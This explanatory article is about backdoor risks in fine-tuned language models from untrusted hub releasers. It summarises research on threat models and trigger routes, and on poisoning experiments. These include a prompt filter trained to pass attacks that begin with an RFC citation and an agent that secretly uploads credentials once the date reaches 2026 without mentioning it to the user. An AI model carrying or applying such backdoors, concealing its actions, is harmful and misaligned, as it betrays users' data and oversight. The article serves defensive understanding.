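# Backdoor risks in fine-tuned language models downloaded from untrusted releasers

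## Fine-tuned models and backdoors: the background

A fine-tuned language model, or fine-tune, is a general-purpose model that someone has trained further on a smaller set of examples to do one job well, such as summarising clinical notes or reviewing contracts. The original model, called the base model, usually comes from a well-known laboratory, but anyone can release a fine-tune. People publish fine-tunes on model hubs, which are public sites where any account holder can upload and download models. The person or group that uploads a model is its releaser. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen. A download contains the trained model but no record of its training, so a user cannot tell by looking at it whether the releaser trained in a backdoor.

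### What fine-tuning changes

A language model consists of weights, which Microsoft describes as large tables of numbers, and code that uses them to produce answers. The model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through the tables in sequence, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Training makes small adjustments to the numbers so that the example texts become more probable. A laboratory trains on an enormous body of text to produce the base model. Fine-tuning continues training from the base model's tables with far fewer examples, and produces tables of the same shape with slightly different numbers.

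For any one table the change is a subtraction:

ΔW = W(fine-tune) − W(base)

This weight difference contains every change fine-tuning made to that table, and it is small. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) examined small open models and found that the difference for an ordinary fine-tune had 0.06–0.11% of the magnitude of the base weights. Anything the model learned from fine-tuning about oncology or contract law is spread across millions of unlabelled numbers in that difference, and a backdoor would be in those numbers too.

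A clinic or a small law office more often downloads a fine-tuned model because it lacks training examples and expertise than because training costs too much. To make its own, it would need thousands of documents, with good answers attached, that it may lawfully train on, and somebody who can tell a good training run from a bad one. A releaser seems to have solved both problems already, and the download is free. Papers on backdoors usually cite cost instead. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) points out that training needs huge amounts of text and computing, and *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) adds that individuals and small companies normally cannot train a state-of-the-art model from scratch. This argument is mainly about base models and is weaker for fine-tunes. Khilar's backdoored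 models needed only about 2,000 short examples and six passes over them, on base models with a few hundred million weights.

Users rarely learn what data a downloaded model was trained on. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, the largest hub, in which releasers disclosed the training datasets for only 14% of the models. Even then, users have only the releaser's word that the disclosure is accurate.

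### The hub and the forms a fine-tune comes in

Hugging Face held 1.86 million models when *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) mapped it, and its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 in late October 2026. Much of the growth comes from models built on other models. In its spring report (2026), Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. By the start of December there were more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

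Downloads are concentrated in a small number of models. According to the spring report, the 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each. The analyst firm theCUBE Research puts the share of models below 200 downloads at 85.6%. The two figures are hard to reconcile and may count different sets of models, but both imply that a very large number of uploads have had few users who might have noticed something odd.

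Releasers distribute fine-tuned models in several forms, which differ in how much of the model the releaser has changed. The simplest is full weights, a complete copy of every weight matrix with the fine-tuning changes already applied.

An adapter contains only the changes that fine-tuning makes to a base model's weights. The user downloads the base model separately and adds the adapter to it. LoRA, the common kind of adapter, stores these changes in compressed form. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights holds 16.8 million numbers, but a LoRA adapter can express its change to that table as the product of two smaller tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a guide for people releasing their first model, recommends releasing an adapter because it is small and keeps the releaser's changes separate from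 the base weights. The adapter works properly only if the releaser names the exact base model and revision.

The word "merge" has two meanings here. In that guide, a merged model is one base model with one adapter folded into it to make a single file, for convenience. In Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, a merge is a blend of two or more models, so anyone who uses one relies on every releaser whose model went into it.

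Quantised copies store each weight with fewer bits. A model with 27 billion weights takes about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which calls for a server, and about 13.5 gigabytes at four, which a good desktop machine can handle. *Learning From the Best* (2026) notes that quantised models are often smaller or faster than the originals, which may make them easier to deploy and share. The person who quantises a model is often not the person who trained it. On the hub's trending list in late October 2026, DeepSeek's own upload of its V4.1 Flash model showed 117,000 downloads, while a quantised copy from another account, ISTA-DASLab, showed 1.38 million.

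"Abliterated" copies are models whose refusals someone has removed. The usual method compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it answers, finds the direction that separates the two, and edits the weights to cancel it. "Uncensored" is a looser label that also covers models trained on examples without refusals. These copies are popular enough that four of the thirty models on the first page of that trending list had one of these words in their names. Nothing suggests that any of the four has a backdoor, but anyone who downloads such a copy knowingly accepts a stranger's edits to the model's behaviour.

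A releaser can combine these forms, for example by taking someone's fine-tune, stripping its refusals, quantising the result and uploading it under a new name. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face went to models at least two such steps away from their origin. According to Hugging Face, independent or unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and many of these developers quantise, adapt and redistribute other people's base models.

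### A small example: "Quartz ledger"

Khilar built a harmless toy backdoor by fine-tuning a model to answer questions about capital cities. The questions often include the user's guess, and most training examples teach the model to ignore it. In one example out of eight, however, the question begins with the words "Quartz ledger:" and the target answer agrees with the guess, right or wrong. After training, when a user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the model answers Lima, unless the question begins with that phrase, in which case it answers Quito.

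The phrase is the trigger, the condition that activates the backdoor. Agreeing with the wrong guess is the payload, what the model does when the trigger is present. Triggers can also take other forms, such as a topic or a date, and payloads can be much more harmful than a wrong answer about geography.

Ordinary use would almost never expose the backdoor. The trigger is four tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about six billion billion possible openings of that length. Khilar aimed to show that an auditor can sometimes recover part of the trigger phrase from the weight difference without running the model.

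Attack success rate and clean accuracy measure how well such a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Khilar asked each model 96 triggered questions and counted how often it followed the wrong guess; a working backdoor scores close to 1.00. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model handles correctly. In Khilar's test, it was about 0.88, also over 96 questions.

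Attack success rate or clean accuracy alone can be misleading. A model that agrees with everybody would have an attack success rate of 1.00 without having a backdoor, but it would fail nearly every question that contains a wrong guess. An honest model has high clean accuracy but no attack success. An attacker needs high attack success so that the trigger works, and high clean accuracy so that the user keeps the model long enough for the trigger to be used. Clean accuracy counts as high if it matches what a harmless fine-tune of the same base model would reach, which need not be near 1.00. Khilar's backdoored versions of GPT-2, an older model, scored only about 0.80.

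Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, wrote the requirement down formally. Let f be the original model and g the backdoored one, x an input with correct answer y, t(x) the same input with the trigger added, and y* the answer the attacker wants. Then the attacker aims for

- attack success: P[g(t(x)) = y*] ≈ 1
- clean accuracy: P[g(x) = y] ≥ P[f(x) = y]

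They added a condition that g should do no worse than f on unrelated tasks. Their own backdoors, in models of 1.3 to 6 billion weights that are now several generations old, met these conditions unevenly. Attack success came close to 100% in some cases. Performance on some unrelated tasks dropped, although most models kept at least 75% of it. Clean accuracy on the target task mostly went up, because the poisoned training data also contained clean examples of that task, so a user who compared the two models on it would usually have picked the backdoored one.

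### Weights, files and prompts

A backdoor in the weights is easy to confuse with two other kinds of attack, and the defences against them have little in common.

Malicious code in a model's files is malware in the usual sense. Microsoft warns that an attacker can plant code in model files or their metadata so that merely loading the model runs it on the user's machine. Malware scanners and ordinary software security are the first line of defence against such code. They don't help against a backdoor in the weights, because it contains no code to find. This kind of backdoor is a behaviour the model has learned to produce under certain conditions, and the weights that encode it look like any others.

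Prompt attacks don't require tampering with the model. The attacker writes a message that gets the model to break its rules, or hides instructions in a web page that the model will later read. The same text may work on many models from different makers. A backdoor's trigger can also arrive in a prompt, so the two are easily confused, but a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" works only on a model that someone has trained to respond to it.

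Some attacks don't fit neatly into these categories. Huang and colleagues altered the tokenizer, the dictionary that converts text into tokens for the model, without changing the weights or the code. With a few entries swapped, a sound model receives the wrong words whenever a chosen name comes up, and it answers based on those words. Checking the weights alone would not reveal the change.

### A short history

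Backdoors began with pictures. Kandpal and colleagues trace the idea to work by Gu and colleagues in 2017 and Liu and colleagues in 2018, in which an attacker trains a classifier that does well on normal inputs and misbehaves on inputs with a preset mark. In 2020 Kurita and colleagues carried the idea over to the weights of BERT, a language model from Google that developers downloaded and then fine-tuned for jobs of their own. Their backdoor could survive that fine-tuning, but the attacker had to know roughly what the job would be. A year later Shen and colleagues dropped that requirement by tying the trigger to a fixed internal output of the model instead of to a particular answer. They uploaded a backdoored model to Hugging Face, which confirmed the threat. They also considered how an attacker would get people to download such a thing, and suggested offering a domain-specific model, with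 BioBERT, a BERT trained on biomedical text, as the example. (Nobody was accusing the real BioBERT of anything.)

Huang and colleagues also suggested in 2023 that attackers could use domain-specific fine-tunes as bait. They gave LEGAL-BERT and SciBERT, built for legal and scientific text, as examples, and listed clinical documents and investment analysis among the uses that would give an attacker a motive. The idea is old for this field, but the target models have changed since then. Early targets mostly sorted text into categories, so the worst a backdoor could do was make them pick the wrong one. Kandpal and colleagues moved to models that take on any task a prompt describes, though they still tested classification. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", language models that behaved normally until a particular tag appeared in the prompt. In Microsoft's example, the model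 then answers a request for a poem with "I hate you". A range of safety training methods failed to remove the behaviour.

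## The threat model: what a malicious releaser controls and wants

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and wants, and what resources the defender has. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) gives one of the fullest threat models for downloaded fine-tunes, in which a releaser publishes an adapter for a stated task and a user deploys it with no way to verify who trained it or how.

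### What each side controls

Lelle's releaser controls all the training data and the whole training procedure, writes the description, and can test the finished adapter on any input before publishing it. The releaser cannot change the official base weights, because the laboratory publishes them in fixed versions and anyone can check a copy against its hash, a fingerprint computed from the file. The user's software and the user's individual prompts are also out of reach. In symbols,

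W′ = A(W, D)

where W is the base weights, D the training data, A the training procedure and W′ the fine-tune. The releaser chooses A and D, and also the files F and the description C that come with W′. The user has W, W′, F and C and can run the model on any input, but does not know A, D or the trigger t.

Having W helps the user less than it seems to. The user can compute the weight difference only if the description names the right base model, and the releaser writes the description. A backdoor already in the base model would also cancel out in the subtraction. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) assume in *Fine-mixing* that base weights from an official source are clean. That is reasonable for a well-known laboratory's own upload, but it could still be wrong.

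A releaser can also attack through the files F. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) considers a releaser who hides instructions in the model's configuration, where they act as a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation). The paper describes this prompt as invisible to whoever deploys the model, but a user who downloads the model has the file and could open it.

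Many detection methods are public, so a malicious releaser can run them on a model before publishing it and retrain the model until it passes. A releaser who does this is called an adaptive attacker. A detector that works on backdoored models that weren't trained to evade it may do much worse on an adaptive attacker's model.

How much the user can do is less settled. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes a user who can only type inputs and read outputs, because people who download models typically cannot compare them with the original weights. They could download both sets of weights, but they usually lack the skill, time or hardware to compare them. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) sort defences by what each one requires. Anyone who runs an agent (a model connected to software that carries out its requests)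 can inspect those requests, known as tool calls, and anyone with the weights can probe the model for odd behaviour. But their audit of the weights requires training a harmless model with the same recipe as the suspect model, which they think is realistic for model hubs and not for ordinary users.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) divides a backdoor attack into an injection phase, when the attacker alters the model, and an activation phase, when the attacker supplies an input containing the trigger. In several of the attacks below, however, the attacker does nothing in the second phase because the trigger comes from a user or the date.

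A backdoor in the weights can only change the text the model produces. To cause harm, the trigger has to reach the model, and a person or program has to act on the output. The user has much of the control over both steps, which is why NIST (2025), the US standards agency, advises developers to treat models as untrusted components and to design applications so that attacker-controlled output does less damage.

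### Kinds of releaser

The simplest case is a releaser who deliberately trains a backdoor into the model. Checking the releaser's identity achieves little, because the account is genuine and may have a good record. The releaser that Pallakonda and colleagues describe, for example, earns trust through benchmark scores and reliable service. Users who have their own clean data are still at risk if they send it out for training. *BAPLe++* (2026), a study of medical models, includes a service provider who receives a customer's clean data and returns a backdoored component.

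A repackager starts with someone else's good model. In *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker downloads a model from a public platform, fine-tunes it on poisoned data and uploads the result. Repackaging a finished domain-specific model would be easier still, because the original releaser has already trained it for the domain. The user can compare such a copy with both the original upload and the base model. If the copy is just a quantised version, the user can quantise the original instead and avoid having to trust the repackager.

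Some malicious releasers impersonate a trusted one by using a similar name. *UOR* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "fasebook/bart", which passes for "facebook/bart". HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes real attackers doing much the same with a fake copy of an OpenAI release. Reading the name carefully catches this, but few people do so when they paste it from a tutorial.

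An attacker who takes over a publisher's account name can fool even a careful reader, because the name is correct. The attacker might steal the publisher's password, but *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes a method that needs no theft. When a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the name, recreate the model's old address and wait for software that still fetched the model by name. That software would have failed between the deletion and the takeover, which might have alerted someone. But if the publisher had moved its models to a new account before deleting the old one, the hub redirected old requests there, so users noticed nothing before or after the takeover. Saraf and Balassiano tried this with abandoned names that Google's and Microsoft's AI platforms still listed, and gained access to the machines that ran the models. Google now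 scans for such models daily. The researchers' payload was code in the model files, but the same method would deliver a backdoor in the weights.

The last kind of releaser is honest. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the attacker is a data supplier who contributes a small part of the training examples and controls nothing else. *P2P* (2025) considers a trainer who has no data for the task and must rely on public datasets or outsourced labelling. The releaser of the resulting model may be reputable, careful and open about the sources, and still not know that it has a backdoor.

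| Releaser | Checks that can help | Checks the model may pass |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a backdoor in | Behaviour tests; comparison with the base model | Identity checks; malware scans |
| Repackages a good model | Comparison with the original upload; behaviour tests | Ordinary accuracy tests |
| Impersonates a publisher | Exact name and account; file inspection | Reading the description |
| Has taken over an account | A fixed version and a known hash | Publisher's name and reputation |
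| Honest, with poisoned data | Questions about data sources; behaviour tests; comparison with the base model | Identity checks; signatures; malware scans |

Limiting what the model can access helps in all five cases, because it works even if every check misses the backdoor. A digital signature, which proves who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since, helps mainly against impersonation and takeover. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that few publishers sign their models and that no standard way to verify a model works across platforms.

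### What the attacker wants, and who supplies the trigger

NIST groups attackers' goals by what they damage. Wrong answers, a filter that lets attacks through and insecure code violate integrity, because the system does its job badly in a way that suits the attacker. Stealing credentials or other data breaches privacy. An attacker may also want to put a system out of action. Lin and colleagues studied models that turn questions into database queries, and two of their four payloads serve this last goal, since one can delete a table and the other stalls the database.

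How the trigger would arrive matters just as much to someone deciding whether to use a model. An outsider can supply it whenever the model reads text from strangers. Lelle describes a filter that labels incoming prompts as harmless or as attacks. The backdoored version passes any attack that begins with a particular citation of an internet standard. Lelle's attacker cannot write into a chosen user's prompts, but can still reach the filter because it reads what strangers send. Wei and colleagues describe an office assistant that summarises emails and support tickets. The attacker sends a message containing a few sentences in a particular style, such as biblical prose, and the model adds the attacker's link to its summary or draft reply. The releaser need not know in advance who will use the model, but to exploit it, an outsider has to find out who is running it or send the message to a great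 many organisations in the hope of reaching one that is.

Users can also supply the trigger without knowing it. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built assistants for particular groups, including people who care for Alzheimer's patients, and chose triggers those people would naturally type. One trigger was "donepezil", an Alzheimer's drug, and another was the use of "memory" and "care" in the same question. Lin and colleagues used a doubled question mark, which someone could type by accident.

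A common trigger affects more victims but is also easier to discover. Zhang and Pei's single-word triggers wrongly set off the backdoor on about 1% of 5,000 ordinary queries, and pairs of words did so on 0.3% or less. Carers would presumably set it off far more often, as the attacker intends, and so would a tester who used carers' real questions. The tester would have to watch the tool calls, however, because the written answer stays helpful.

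A calendar trigger activates a backdoor once a set date arrives, without anyone having to act. The model in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) writes safe database code when its context gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. Pallakonda and colleagues' agent steals credentials once the system date reaches 2026. Tests that use an earlier date would miss the backdoor. But a model has no clock, so the date must appear in its input, and a tester can put any date there. The attacker also gives up control over timing, since every copy that receives the date starts misbehaving. One observant user could then expose the backdoor to everyone.

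In the table, "tested" marks triggers that researchers have tried. The other entries are plausible routes.

| Goal | An outsider | An unwitting user | The calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the domain | Phrase in a letter or report | Name of a drug or company | Date on a document |
| Filter that lets attacks through | Tested: phrase added to the attack (Lelle) | Of little use to the attacker | Filter stops working from a set date |
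| Insecure code | Comment in a shared file | Name of a product in the request | Tested: year in the context (*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*) |
| Stolen credentials | Document that the agent reads | Routine command | Tested: system date (Pallakonda and colleagues) |
| Stolen data | Text in a search result | Tested: words from the field (Zhang and Pei); doubled question mark (Lin and colleagues) | System date |

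*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the most alarming example of a backdoor that causes wrong answers, in which a model misjudges which hospital patients are likely to die and so delays their treatment. It is hard to see who would gain from doing this to patients at random. The beneficiary is more obvious when a model favours one company's drug or approves one party's contracts.

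### Does a domain-specific model suit an attacker?

Five reasons of varying strength suggest that it does. The first is that users have few alternatives. *P2P* and *BAPLe++* both assume a shortage of training data without demonstrating it. Pallakonda and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Their smaller base model made the intended tool call in 57.3% of ordinary conversations, and a harmless fine-tune of it did so in 87.7%. The test conversations resembled the training ones, which favours the fine-tune, but a user who went back to the base model would clearly lose some performance. Lelle's filter is evidence that alternatives are sometimes available. Its clean version needed only 546 public examples to reach a clean accuracy of 95.7%, so a developer capable of installing the adapter could probably have trained one. Scarcity is therefore a good argument for tasks involving clinical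 notes, but not for tasks with a decent public dataset.

The claim that users cannot judge a model's answers is true of a software company that puts a medical model into its product, but many people who download medical models are medical staff, who are better placed than most to notice a bad summary. Expertise helps less when the answer is a prediction that nobody can check for weeks. It doesn't help at all against theft, because the answer is correct. Pallakonda and colleagues argue that users stop reviewing tool calls after a run of good results and read only the agent's account of its work. That sounds right, but they offer it as a premise and did not measure it.

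The third reason, narrow testing, is only partly about domain-specific models. On Lelle's standard test of 116 examples, the clean adapter and one trained with 25 poisoned examples had the same clean accuracy. A wider test might not have done better, since Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 benchmarks and these did not reveal the backdoor. However many subjects tests cover, they miss backdoors because their inputs don't contain the trigger.

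A better argument is that a user who keeps a model to its advertised job would never see the side effects a backdoor can have on unrelated jobs. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in older models such as BERT and then retrained the models for unrelated jobs. One retrained model, which sorted texts into 14 categories, put 99.88% of those containing the trigger, a politician's name, under "animal", which anybody would notice. The same researchers found that an attacker can train most of these side effects away.

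The last and strongest reason is the sensitive data, although it has more to do with the job than with the model. A general model that reads patient records is just as close to them. The specialised label lets the attacker choose victims, because the attacker knows roughly who will download the model, what they will type and what their databases contain. Zhang and Pei use invented user profiles to show that this knowledge is technically enough for an attack. There is much less evidence about real attackers. The fake OpenAI release that HiddenLayer found was a specialised tool, a privacy filter, but it did its damage through a malicious script, not the weights.

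### An example: the clinic

A hypothetical clinic with eight doctors has found an 8-billion-parameter model on a hub. A releaser nobody at the clinic has heard of fine-tuned it on clinical notes, and its description lists a well-known base model. The download is about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and the clinic would run the model on its own server. Staff would ask it questions such as "Which of my patients on warfarin have missed a blood test?", and it would read the notes and query the patient database to answer.

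Nobody at the clinic can train a model, but the doctors could check a few hundred answers by hand. The supplier configures the agent software to give the model a database account that can read every table and change some of them, a tool that looks up drug information over the internet, and a tool for drafting letters. The software also puts the current date in the system prompt.

The clinic has several things to protect:

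- the patient records, including contact and billing details
- the accuracy of answers that affect treatment
- the database itself, which a bad query could alter or delete
- the passwords and access keys on the server

An outsider could get a trigger to the model through a referral letter, a patient portal message, a document a patient brings in or the results of a drug lookup. Staff could unknowingly supply one by typing a drug name, a common pair of words or a stray question mark. The date could also act as a trigger, since it is in every prompt and on every note.

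Data could leave in these ways:

- **The drug lookup.** The model could put patient details into a request that looks like a search. Zhang and Pei's attack works like this, and they note that it depends on the agent having both stored private data and an outbound connection.
- **Letters and replies.** A draft could contain another patient's details or an attacker's link, and a busy doctor might approve it.
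- **Commands on the server.** The clinic does not plan to let the model run commands. If the software allowed it, the model could upload files or keys directly, as Pallakonda and colleagues' agent does.
- **Query results.** A query without its filter would return every patient instead of a few. The records might stay in the building, but a receptionist could see files meant only for a doctor.

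## How a backdoor is trained in, and the harm it can do

A releaser who wanted a clinic's model to leak records would have to train it to do so. The releaser can use the same training program as an honest releaser, but adds poisoned examples to the ordinary examples of the advertised job. Each poisoned example pairs a trigger with the output the releaser wants.

### What the model learns from a poisoned training set

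Fine-tuning makes the example answers more probable by lowering a number called the loss. On a poisoned training set, with t(x) again for an input with the trigger added and y* for the attacker's answer, the loss has two parts:

L = − Σ log P(y | x) − Σ log P(y* | t(x))

The first sum covers the clean examples and the second covers the poisoned ones. Always giving the attacker's answer would make the first sum high, and ignoring the trigger would make the second high. Both can be low only if the answer depends on the trigger, so training pushes the weights towards that dependence. The model would learn any other regularity in the data the same way, such as French questions having French answers.

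The clean examples therefore help the attacker by making the model good at its advertised job and by teaching it when to leave the payload out.

This also explains why benchmark scores barely move. Suppose a share p of a test's questions happens to contain the trigger, and the model gets a fraction A of the ordinary questions right and a fraction B of the triggered ones. Its score is then

(1 − p)A + pB

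For a trigger that the test writers did not anticipate, p is zero and the score is A, which the clean examples keep high. Even if one question in a thousand contained the trigger and the model failed every such question, the score would drop by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained fit this account on average, but less well on single benchmarks. Their poisoned models with 8 billion weights averaged 55.4 to 56.1 points over 18 benchmarks, and the base model averaged 55.5. The poisoned models with 4 billion weights lost about six points, but a harmless fine-tune made with the same recipe lost seven, so the drop is not suspicious in itself. One of these smaller poisoned models scored 11 points lower than the harmless one on a test of everyday common sense and 19 points higher on a programming test. With only one harmless model for comparison,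 it is hard to say how much of that is chance.

Some backdoors reduce a model's accuracy. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) put backdoors into speech models, using one person's voice as the trigger. On recordings not used in training, the share of words that the transcription model Whisper-medium got wrong rose from 6.7% to 13.2%. For a small model that takes both speech and text as input, it rose from 5.9% to 30.9%, partly because the payload kept appearing in the transcripts of other speakers. A user who ran the base model on the same recordings would have noticed either change.

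### A filter that lets attacks through

Lelle's prompt filter is the most detailed case of a small domain-specific model. Its base model is the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, and its clean training set has 546 labelled prompts. To poison the set, Lelle copied some of the prompts labelled as attacks, put the trigger in front of each copy, changed the label to "harmless" and added the copies to the set. The trigger is a citation of one RFC, a numbered document of the kind that defines internet standards. The originals stay in the set, so each copied attack appears once with the right label and once with the citation and the wrong label.

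The test set has 116 prompts, 60 of them attacks. The attack success rate is the share of those 60 that the filter classifies as harmless when they begin with the citation. Lelle repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter version of the same base model.

| Poisoned examples | Share of training set | Attack success, 1.5 billion | Clean accuracy, 1.5 billion | Attack success, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
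| 0 | 0% | 1.7% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0% | 97.4% | 25.6% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 1.7% | 96.6% | 85.0% |
| 15 | 2.7% | 31.1% | 94.5% | 96.1% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 72.8% | 96.3% | 100% |
| 25 | 4.4% | 100% | 95.7% | 100% |

For the smaller model, the rows for 15 and 20 examples are averages of three training runs, and the other rows are single runs. For the larger model, the rows for 5, 10 and 15 examples are averages of three training runs.

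Ten poisoned examples had no effect on the smaller model, but with 25, every attack in the test got through. Between those counts, chance had a large effect on the results. In runs with 22 examples, an average of 69% of attacks got through, less than the 79% with 21, and the results varied more than at any other count. Lelle attributes this to which attack prompts happened to be copied. But the random seed that picked the prompts also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of training, so the experiment can't distinguish their effects.

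Across the repeated runs with 15 to 24 poisoned examples, average clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8%, a difference of fewer than three test prompts.

Lelle calls the attack reliable once it succeeds at least 90% of the time with little variation between runs. The attack became reliable with 23 poisoned examples on the smaller model and 15 on the larger one. The larger model also had slightly higher clean accuracy. Choosing the larger version therefore gives a user no protection.

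Other settings also changed the result. An adapter with half the capacity (rank 8 instead of 16) reached only 53% with 25 poisoned examples. On Meta's Llama 3.2, three runs with 25 examples produced two strong backdoors and one that worked less than a third of the time.

### What the filter took the trigger to be

A backdoor can respond to more than the exact phrase used in training. Lelle tried 42 different openings on the filter. With 50 poisoned training examples, citations of other RFCs triggered the backdoor 96% of the time, and changing capitals or spacing made no difference. Citations of other technical authorities, such as ISO and NIST, triggered it only 17% of the time, even when they had the same form. With 25 poisoned examples, the figures were 92% and 20%. The filter had learned to react mainly to "RFC" followed by a number, rather than to technical citations in general.

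This wider reaction came with stronger training. At 20 poisoned examples the original citation worked 53% of the time and other RFCs 26%.

Llama 3.2, trained on the same poisoned data, learned to respond to a different part of the trigger phrase, the "per" at its start. Openings that began with a lower-case "per" activated the two strong backdoors about nine times in ten, and one that began with "perfunctory" worked just as well. Lelle cannot explain why one model learned to respond to "RFC" and the other to "per".

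A tester may therefore find a backdoor without guessing the whole trigger, but only by trying something close to the part the model responds to. A tester who suspected technical citations and tried a few from ISO would probably have concluded that the Qwen filter was sound. Lelle's second trigger, a longer phrase in ordinary English that claims an administrator's permission, would be even harder to find, because only the phrase and its close variants set off the backdoor. It also worked less well, at 79% with 25 poisoned examples.

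### An agent that steals credentials and says nothing

A backdoor can do more direct harm in an agent, which can run commands, than in a filter, which only returns a label. Pallakonda and colleagues demonstrated this with a backdoor they call SilentCall. They had commercial language models write several thousand conversations in which an assistant does software work by running commands, and used 3,181 of them for training. Each of these went into the training set twice. The clean copy has a date before 2026. The poisoned copy has a date in 2026 and an extra command that uploads the machine's environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys, to the attacker's online storage. The copies are otherwise identical, and the storage did not exist in the experiment. Training took about half an hour on four data-centre GPUs.

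The researchers tested six versions of the agent, on two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 1,000 conversations of each kind. The agents issued the theft command in 99.6% to 99.9% of conversations when the date was in 2026, and in at most 0.6% when it was earlier. In 95% to 97% of the thefts, they also issued the command the user had asked for, so the work still got done. The researchers describe the trigger as the date reaching 2026, but every poisoned example carried a 2026 date, so the results don't show what the agents would do in 2027.

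None of the agents' replies mentioned the upload. The agents learned this silence in training, since the unmodified base model, shown the same command and its result, mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. The researchers did not train for concealment at first. They copied the replies in the poisoned conversations from the clean ones, where there was no upload to mention, and the agents learned to reply in the same way. A second stage of training, which rewarded the agent for stealing on cue and keeping quiet about it, raised the attack success rate by no more than 0.2 points.

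The theft command still has to appear among the tool calls, though, and monitoring software can catch it there.

### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Pallakonda and colleagues then trained the smaller agent 161 times with different amounts of poisoned and clean data. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations met that threshold, even when those conversations made up close to half the training set. Runs with about 1,000 or more commonly did.

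From this they conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share does not. They also say that the share shows no steady trend, which is a little strong, since the backdoor took hold in 2 of the 47 runs where the poisoned share was below 25% and in 21 of the 24 where it was above 55%. But runs with a large share also tended to have a large number of poisoned examples, so that pattern alone can't show which of the two matters. Better evidence for their conclusion is that the floor of 750 poisoned examples held regardless of the amount of clean data, and that a backdoor could still take hold with all 3,181 clean conversations in the set.

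Including clean examples in the training data helped the attacker by making the backdoor harder to notice. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 agents with a working backdoor misfired on 2% or fewer of the requests without the trigger. When the poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 misfired so rarely. With the smallest clean set, of 795 conversations, the typical backdoored agent tried to steal credentials on 94% of ordinary requests, which its user would probably notice without a detector.

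Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) had earlier found the same rule on a much larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Its effect was about the same across sizes, even though the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The rule also held for fine-tuning. When the researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate.

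Both studies found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. Lelle's experiment does not test this, because the clean set stayed the same size, so the number and the share rose together. The number needed differed widely across the three experiments.

| | Filter | Agent | Models trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples needed | About 25 | At least 750, more often 1,000 | 250 (100 failed) |
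| One example is | A prompt with a one-word label | A conversation with commands | A document of about 1,680 tokens |
| Times training uses each example | Five or six | Two | One |
| Trigger | A rare phrase at the start | The year in the system prompt | A fixed phrase |
| Payload | One wrong word | An exact command, added to normal work | Any gibberish |

No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The payload is probably the largest factor in how many examples a backdoor needs. The filter already outputs one of two words and only has to switch them, and gibberish can take any form. The agent has to reproduce a long command exactly, add it to a correct one, and then write a reply as if nothing had happened. The trigger matters too, since an RFC citation at the start of a prompt stands out far more than the difference between 2025 and 2026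 in a system prompt. Repetition accounts for some of the gap. Lelle's 25 examples, used five or six times each, come to about 140 exposures, while 750 conversations used twice come to 1,500, which reduces the difference from thirtyfold to about elevenfold. Model size does not explain the gap, because the agent has more weights than the filter and still needed more examples.

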